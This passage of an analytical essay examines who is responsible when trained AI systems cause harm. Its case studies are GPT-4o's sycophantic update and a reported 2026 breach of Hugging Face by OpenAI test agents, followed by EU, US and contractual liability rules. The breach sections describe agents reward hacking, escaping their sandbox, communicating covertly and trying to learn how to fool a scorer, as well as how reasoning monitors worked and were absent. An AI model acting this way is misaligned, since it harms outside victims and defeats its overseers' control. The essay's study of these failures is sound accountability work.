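In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

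OpenAI trains such updates by fine-tuning a model on good answers and then applying reinforcement learning with several rewards at once. These may measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Developers choose how much each reward counts. For this update, they added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when they tested it alone, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

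An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and training compares two possible answers.

| Answer | Main reward | Reward from user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If user ratings have weight t and the main reward has weight 1 − t, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3t and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3t, so the honest answer scores higher as long as t is below one third. If t starts at 0.2 and each of two changes effectively raises it by 0.1, either change alone brings t to 0.3, and the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. Both together raise t to 0.4, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. A team that tested the changes separately would find nothing wrong, even though every number in the calculation came from a person's decision.

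OpenAI also tested the combined model. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the developers had just added to the training. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that uses those ratings. This is the problem Ghanem describes, in which a reviewer shares the author's blind spots.

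OpenAI also had people try the model by hand, and some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. These testers were the most independent check the company had. OpenAI weighed their unease against good results from every other check and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A vague feeling is weak evidence against a release, and many careful managers would probably have made the same decision. The lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged such behaviour. They knew about this kind of harm and could have measured it before release, so any gap in responsibility is small.

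Correcting the model was fairly quick. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The developers had failed to predict the behaviour, but they could reverse it because they had kept the old weights, although they could not take back advice that people had already acted on.

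OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. Willison (2025) called the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on an outage. In the second, OpenAI accepted responsibility for how it interpreted users' feedback, though it named no individual. It also promised to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as possible reasons to block a release, even when its metrics look good, and critics can now hold it to that promise.

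### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each AI agent in the test, ExploitGym, received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to obtain a secret code. OpenAI switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

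Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' records for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

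OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces much of the agents' behaviour to training, though no one at OpenAI told them to attack anybody. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and received a high reward, which made similar reward hacking more likely in future. OpenAI later searched the records of one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had increasingly probed parts of the computer system outside their task as training went on.

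OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an approved tool. It believes they generalised from this and began to exchange messages through other channels, even on tasks they were supposed to do alone. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

Tasks with no solution made matters worse. On 8 May, for example, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it wasn't allowed to access. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying and eventually attempted to get online through a server that supplied software packages. ExploitGym had the same defect on a larger scale. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task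 was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

The investigators differ somewhat on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the secret codes, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive, but repairing the impossible tasks or rewarding agents for reporting them might have.

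OpenAI's staff received warnings that make the breach a much less convincing example of behaviour that training produced and nobody foresaw. Without those warnings, a defender of Matthias could call it a good example.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage still didn't know how significant this was |
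| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy traffic crashed the package server, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Staff closed the known weaknesses and rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on 7 July |
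| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker using AI | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity on the package server | Staff began stopping the tests and connected them to the break-in the next day |

The agents were back on the internet less than two days after OpenAI rebuilt the server. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, two weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue, and OpenAI discovered its own role nine days later.

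OpenAI does worse on Hilbert's test of foreseeable harm when judged by what it knew in July rather than in April. In April, an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents might have seemed far-fetched. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents in its test of hacking ability had taken over one of its own servers. It then restarted the test, with safeguards still reduced, in an environment that agents had recently broken. Nobody could have confidently predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim, but harm of this type was a clear risk.

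It's less clear that any one person should bear the blame. The team that saw the message board in May knew something that the leaders handling the outage in July did not, and the on-call staff in June may have thought they were seeing a hacking test behave normally. Matthias requires a responsible person to know the relevant facts, and perhaps nobody at OpenAI knew enough of them at once. But a company can decide who has to report such things to whom, and OpenAI had not done this well enough, so the staff's ignorance excuses them more than it excuses the company.

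As a further safeguard, OpenAI runs monitors that read the reasoning its models write out as they work and look for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations in which the breach occurred. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had already used its knowledge of this incident to make the system better at finding such behaviour.

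In an experiment after the breach, OpenAI ran the models with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had a good reason to leave these safeguards off, since testing a restrained model doesn't measure its full ability. But without them, safety depended much more on the isolated environment, so the company should have been quicker to stop when that environment failed.

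After the breach, OpenAI blocked the test and locked away the research model's weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model. It also paused some reinforcement learning on newer models. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. These changes address the causes OpenAI found, but most of the evidence so far comes from the company's own descriptions of them.

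### Who was able to check the account

OpenAI published its technical report and the shorter article on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the article it admitted fault, writing that they "should have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was blunter, reporting that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

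A developer's own report can draw on training records that nobody else has, and outsiders might never have learned of the on-call decision in June if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. Early accounts tend to change as people learn more. In July, the company described the second model involved as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), while the August report calls it a prototype never meant for release. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists other revisions and argues that corrections are no sign of failure if the organisations date and explain them. Still, a company that writes its own report decides which decisions to describe and in how much detail, and it knows that its victims, regulators and competitors will read the result. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone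 knew who was behind it, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted, so OpenAI also had possible legal claims to consider.

METR's investigation checked part of the account from outside the company. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They could publish the scope and terms of their work without OpenAI's approval, but the company could remove any other non-public information. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

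The investigators are also unusually frank about the weaknesses of their work. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They saw that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

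The scope was a more serious limitation. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first signs in May and the discovery on 19 July. The agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective, and how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. So there is fairly good outside evidence of what the agents did, but almost everything known about the developers' choices comes from the developers. In late July, shortly before agreeing to this scope, METR called for independent investigations that would also trace misconduct to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies would work, as The Decoder reported. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

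The NTSB had much more freedom to investigate Uber. Congress charges it with investigating accidents, and it examined the company's driver training, its safety policies and its decision to reduce the crew from two people to one. Much of the case against Uber comes from those parts of the investigation. If the company had written the only report, and outsiders could have studied only the car's behaviour and the video of Vasquez, she would probably look much more blameworthy than she does.

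### Learning only from failures

Before both the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face breach, someone noticed a warning and someone else decided to carry on. This does not show that developers should always stop when someone is uneasy, because even perfect reports on these incidents would describe only failures.

Suppose a company releases 100 updates and five turn out badly. Testers had expressed unease about four of those five, but also about 38 of the 95 that turned out well. Anyone who reads only the failure reports will find that people ignored a warning in 80% of cases. But of the 42 updates that drew a warning, only four, just under 10%, went wrong. Whether that risk justifies stopping a release depends on how much harm a bad update would do compared with a delay, and nobody can judge that from the five failures alone.

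The warnings before the breach were much stronger than a tester's unease, because agents had already taken over a server. It would still help to know how often OpenAI's monitoring tools detect network scanning during hacking tests, and how often that scanning is harmless. If on-call staff see such an alert every day, the decision of 27 June looks more understandable, but the alarm system looks worse.

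Public incidents are also an unrepresentative sample of failures. Flattery on that scale was hard to miss, and Hugging Face had its own security staff to detect the break-in. A system that gives slightly worse answers to people who can't compare them may never lead to a report. Developers could reduce this bias by also publishing routine figures, such as how many releases their testers objected to, how many they delayed, and what happened to the ones they released anyway.

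## How laws, courts and contracts assign responsibility

Someone harmed by a trained system can sue without waiting for its developer to publish a report. A court then has to decide who pays, whether or not anyone predicted what the system would do. European and American lawmakers have recently changed some of the rules for such cases, and companies that sell AI tools have written their own rules into their contracts.

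### A defective product without a careless maker

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without showing that the manufacturer was careless. It replaces a 1985 law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

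Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), claimants still have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features". According to the recitals, introductory notes that help courts interpret the rules, this is because people can expect manufacturers to design software so that it doesn't behave dangerously. A manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should therefore remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

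Matthias's robot pet, which learned to gallop and ran into a child, would be an easy case under the directive. Nobody taught it to gallop, but the court would ask only whether the public can expect a household robot not to run into children. A warning in the manual wouldn't free the manufacturer from liability, because the recitals rule out escaping it by listing every conceivable side effect. The directive is stricter here than Hilbert's view that a clear warning can shift responsibility to the user.

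The cancer program is a harder case because a court might find it as safe as anyone could expect if it misses fewer cancers than a good pathologist would. A patient whose cancer it missed might then get no compensation.

The executive stranded on the 34th floor would almost certainly get nothing under the directive, which covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that nobody uses professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a missed deal, or discrimination by itself, so patients couldn't claim merely because a program had favoured others by race. Only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't. These victims would have to rely on other laws, many of which require proof of fault.

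### Learning after the sale

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. Matthias's elevator company makes a similar argument when it points out that the elevator has changed its own parameters since delivery. Under the directive, this defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and the recitals expressly include machine-learning algorithms.

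Under the broad definition of control, a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through another company. If the elevator company can update the elevator's software, it is liable for dangerous behavior that the elevator learned last week.

The directive bases control mainly on the ability to correct the product, whereas Matthias required knowledge of the particular facts, which is close to prediction. Developers of trained systems have often kept the ability to correct them even where they can't predict what the systems will do.

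A manufacturer that tried to avoid liability by giving up the ability to send updates would be selling a learning machine that nobody could repair. A court could well decide that the machine was defective from the start.

A product that changes through learning can also legally count as a new product. Unless product safety rules set a different test, it does so when the change alters its performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. A new ten-year period for bringing claims then begins. If another company makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies the result, it becomes a manufacturer too. A company could easily become one this way by fine-tuning somebody else's model and accidentally making it dangerous.

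Suppose a patient suffers €120,000 of harm from a medical assistant, and a court finds both the assistant and the model inside it defective. The patient can claim the full amount from the company behind either product, and the company that pays can then try to recover part of it from the other. If one company is bankrupt, the patient can still collect everything from the other. Kiener worried that nobody has the means to demand answers from everyone who is responsible. The directive largely solves this problem, at least for compensation, because the victim needs to claim from only one company.

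### Proving a defect nobody can explain

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which could be impossible if they had to explain how a neural network reached its output. The directive makes this easier. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

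If the case is still too technically complex to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that a software fault caused a crash. The victim would lose in a country whose courts normally require near certainty, but with the lighter burden would probably win unless the manufacturer could rebut the presumption that the fault caused the crash.

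The recitals list machine learning as an example of such complexity and add that a claimant doesn't have to explain what makes the AI system hard to understand. Matthias thought the obscurity of neural networks made it unjust to hold anyone responsible, but that obscurity can help the victim in a European court, because the developer chose the technology and knows far more about it.

### Defects nobody could have discovered

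The directive exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. In *Development risks defence in the digital age*, Izquierdo Grau calls this defence one of the pillars of product liability law.

This defence is demanding because the court considers the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, whatever the manufacturer knew. A developer who had never heard of emergent misalignment couldn't use the defence once researchers had published their results. The relevant period can also extend past the release date, because the directive refers to knowledge during the whole time the manufacturer controlled the product. A company that can still update a model therefore has a strong reason to keep up with research on it.

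Courts will have to decide how specifically to describe a defect when judging whether it was undiscoverable. A developer could argue that nobody knew fine-tuning a model on careless code would make it recommend crime. The victim could reply that the general risk of unexpected effects from fine-tuning was well known. The same disagreement about how broadly to describe a harm arose over Hilbert's test of foreseeability, and the directive's wording doesn't settle it.

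People injured by the same undiscoverable defect may also be treated differently in different member states. Member states can keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 rules. They can also introduce new exceptions to it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies them. For victims who have nobody to claim from under the directive, they can use existing compensation schemes or create new ones.

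### Approving a system that will change

The EU's AI Act (2024) sets rules that developers must follow before anyone is harmed. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the developer must assess whether it meets the requirements. The developer must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.

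A system that keeps learning could need a new assessment every day under that rule. The act avoids this by letting the developer specify in advance, in the technical documentation, which changes the system may make. Changes within those limits don't count as substantial modifications. For instance, the developer of a program that sorts emergency patients might let it adjust its own thresholds as long as it still identifies 98% of urgent cases on a fixed test. The developer doesn't need to know which thresholds it will settle on. The 98% requirement resembles the five-minute limit on Matthias's elevator, except that the developer submits it for approval.

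Developers also have to reduce the risk that biased outputs will become data for later learning. A hiring program that rejects older applicants and then learns only from the people the company hired would never receive data showing that those rejections were mistakes.

The act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them, and deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Formal authority is not enough, since Rafaela Vasquez had the authority to brake but little help in staying alert. Farrag and Saber add that the act does not classify coding agents as high-risk, so these duties don't generally apply to the developers who use them.

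The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had also delayed the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Once these duties apply, the two European laws should reinforce each other, because a developer who breaks a safety requirement of the act may also face a presumption that its product was defective.

### The defence that California abolished

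In the United States, claims for compensation mostly depend on state law. California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. As reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and bars them from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

It isn't clear that this defence had ever worked. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, described it as theoretical and apparently never used in the state, but the law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had tried it. The committee's example came from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about discounts, and the airline suggested to a tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own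 actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

AB 316 doesn't make developers liable without fault. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must still prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, breached it by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, and thereby caused the injury. TechNet, a trade association, complained that the bill would remove arguments about foreseeability. Legislators then added a passage that expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The California Legislature's later analysis, *AB 316* (2025), dates the clarifying amendments to 2 September 2025.

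This addition leaves much of Matthias's argument available to defendants. A Californian court would not accept the defence that Matthias's elevator had changed itself, but it would still have to consider evidence that nobody could have predicted the wait. The final wording doesn't go as far as the aim described in an earlier legislative analysis, which was to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably.

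The law may still be useful because it prevents a company from defending itself solely by saying that the software acted autonomously. The company has to explain what it expected, what it tested and why it thought the risk acceptable. Those explanations are the right basis for deciding whether it was careless, and giving them is also a form of accountability.

### Whether a chatbot's words are a product

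Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She argued that the company had designed a dangerous product and offered it to children. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. As Hilbert notes, she also declined, for the time being, to rule that the chatbot's output was speech. In January 2026, Garcia, Character Technologies and Google (another defendant) settled on undisclosed terms before trial, so no jury decided whether the design was defective and no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

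Hilbert reports a proposal by Austin and Levy that words count as a person's speech only if that person knows what they have said. A programmer knows which message a fixed program will display, but the developer of a language model doesn't know what it will write to a particular user. If courts adopted this test, developers who argued that their models are unpredictable might lose free speech protection for the output, even if the same argument helped them against a negligence claim. Others argue that the Constitution protects the output anyway, because users have a right to receive it.

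The distinction between design and words can be hard to apply. If a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves, the words cause the harm, but the developer's choice of objective and safeguards makes those words more likely. Europe has a similar difficulty. The EU recitals treat AI systems as products but exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, and a chatbot's advice seems to be both product and information.

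American courts have also tried other approaches. In a case against Meta and Google about social media, Judge Kuhl held that the law protecting platforms from claims about other people's content doesn't protect their design decisions, such as features that keep people scrolling. A jury then awarded damages. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screened candidates for employers. The 2024 ruling only let the case continue, and the possible "agent" was Workday itself, which had taken over part of the employers' work, not its software. Hilbert's account, that the court held a company liable for the acts of its AI agent, is therefore inaccurate.

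### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Victims can often get compensation without showing that anyone meant to harm them, but a criminal conviction usually requires proof of the defendant's state of mind. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission or intentionally damage it.

If an employee tells an AI agent to break into Hugging Face, the employee's intent is obvious. But if the employee asks the agent to solve a programming task, and the agent breaks into Hugging Face to look for an answer, the employee chose the agent and intended it to do the task, but didn't intend the break-in. A company is normally guilty of a crime that requires intent only if someone who works for it had that intent, so the prosecutor would have to find such a person. The agent's written reasoning might contain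 a detailed plan for the break-in, but the law doesn't treat an agent as a person whose intent can be attributed to the company.

The California committee raised the same question about civil claims that require intent, such as fraud and discrimination. It cited an article by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions. They suggest judging the people who use these systems by objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that a court doesn't have to look for intent in the machine.

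A proposed federal law would go partway in that direction. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes two main provisions. The first would apply the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". The second would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking.

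In both cases, a court would look for fault before the break-in, in the decision to run or release the agent, much as it would trace a drunk driver's crash back to the decision to drive. This approach would make many cases easier to prosecute, because developers test their models' hacking ability and keep the results. After the events of early July, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could break into computers, and the argument would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill couldn't make that breach a crime, however, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

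The description of the first provision puzzlingly attaches recklessness to the agent. Recklessness normally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, and it's unclear how a court would establish that about software. In the second provision, "had reason to know" covers developers who didn't know but should have. Requiring such a person to pay compensation is common, but Murphy also spoke of prison for the heads of AI companies, which is a severe punishment for carelessness.

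The bill may never become law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. Congress had still not passed the bill when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) advised companies to prepare for it.

### What the small print asks of developers

Developers who use coding agents accept another set of rules when they agree to the provider's terms. The software engineering researcher Christoph Treude read fourteen policy documents for nine AI coding tools. According to Farrag and Saber, he found that providers give users the rights to the output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful, however much of the work the tool did by itself.

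Farrag and Saber compared these promises with what the products do. They collected 121 items, 107 of them distinct, including eighteen policy documents from seven providers and the instructions for four coding agents. They then followed a code change through nine steps, from assigning the task to deploying the new version. At each step they recorded who may act, who acts, who has to check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

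| Coding agent | What the instructions describe before a change is merged | Duty to check the output in the provider's terms |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | The agent can't approve or merge its own change | Stated for individual users, but not for volume-licence customers |
| Cursor | An agent can approve changes below a risk level the customer sets | Stated |
| Devin | Advice that a person should review the change | None stated |
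| Claude Code | Advice to review, plus a block in one mode on merging changes no person has approved | Stated |

Cursor's terms of August 2026 make users responsible for evaluating any suggestion they use. If users let the product run code without a manual review, the terms make them "solely responsible for any impact resulting from use of this feature". Although users have the duty to evaluate code, Cursor also sells a feature in which an agent evaluates it for them, judging how risky a change is and approving it if the risk is low enough.

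Farrag and Saber accept that people can remain responsible for a job they have delegated, so they don't call this a contradiction. They object that the record of an approval looks the same whether a person or the agent made the judgement, so nobody could use it to find out whether the customer had done what the contract required.

None of the provider instructions examined describes a record showing that a user did the required checking. GitHub's log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or what they looked at. One safeguard requires a person to click a button before automated tests run on an agent's code, but the person can click it without reading the code. The instructions also describe ways to turn off or bypass thirteen of the fifteen safeguards that block work until a check takes place.

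GitHub also keeps the relevant log entries for only 180 days. Under the European directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but generally no more than ten years after the product reached the market. If a software company relies on this log to show that its engineers reviewed a change, the evidence might be gone long before anyone sues.

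The terms also vary in ways that are hard to justify. GitHub tells individual users to review, test and validate output, but the three documents it gives volume-licence customers contain no such duty. Other providers do give business customers this duty, even though companies may need fewer instructions than individuals. Anthropic states a duty to check in both its consumer and business terms, and Sourcegraph makes its business customers "solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs before use".

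It is difficult to show that no record exists. During the study, Farrag and Saber claimed eight times that something was absent, and later readers refuted five of those claims by finding passages the pair had missed. The main finding still held after two full readings of the relevant instructions, but one overlooked page could weaken it. A second person independently classified only thirteen of the safeguards and mostly agreed with the first. The study has not been peer reviewed. It examines what providers publish, but developers may keep better records of their own, as Sumner did when he rewrote Bun.

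These contracts bind the provider and the customer, not the people whom the resulting software injures. The European directive forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to an injured person by contract. If an agent writes faulty code for a medical app and a patient is hurt, the company that sells the app can't use the agent provider's terms to avoid liability to the patient. Those terms probably make it much harder for the app company, which merged the code, to recover the compensation from the provider, so it may end up paying for all of it.

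The customer is usually an organisation, and the contract doesn't specify who within that company should have done the checking or who is responsible for a particular step such as merging. Managers could still blame the engineer who clicked "approve", so a moral crumple zone can develop even if no contract provides for one.

### Compensation and blame

Laws like the European directive can compensate victims without settling whether anyone is to blame. The directive's recitals justify liability without fault as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology. A manufacturer can insure against the cost or add it to the price, in which case all its customers contribute a little. This may be fair to the victim, but the customers who share the cost aren't to blame for the harm.

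A defender of Matthias can therefore accept the whole directive and still say that there is a responsibility gap. Da Silva describes four gaps, and the directive does not change the one where nobody is culpable.

Liability can still prevent injuries as well as compensate for them. Suppose a safeguard costs €300,000 and would prevent four injuries that cost €100,000 each. A manufacturer that has to pay for every injury saves €100,000 by installing it. If it had to pay only when a court found it careless, it might not install the safeguard, since a court may struggle to say which precautions a developer should have taken against behaviour that nobody programmed. Liability without fault leaves the choice of precautions to the manufacturer, which knows the system best. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, this helps close a control gap, though not for harms the directive excludes, such as purely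 financial losses.

Lawsuits can also force a company to explain itself, because a court can order it to disclose documents that it would never have published. But this benefit depends on how the case ends. Garcia's settlement left the public without a verdict on what Character Technologies should have known. A family may have good reasons to settle, and compensation may matter more to them than a public explanation. But later developers, and anyone who wants to know whether the company deserved blame, learn less from a settlement than from a verdict.

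Criminal law tries to assign blame, so it usually requires fault in a person's knowledge or intentions. The AI Agent Accountability Act would relax this requirement only for developers who had reason to know of a danger. If a developer had no reason to know, and European scientists couldn't have discovered the defect either, the victim might receive neither compensation nor an answer to who was at fault. A country could make compensation available by removing the development-risk defence or setting up a fund, but it shouldn't convict someone who did nothing wrong just to have someone to blame.
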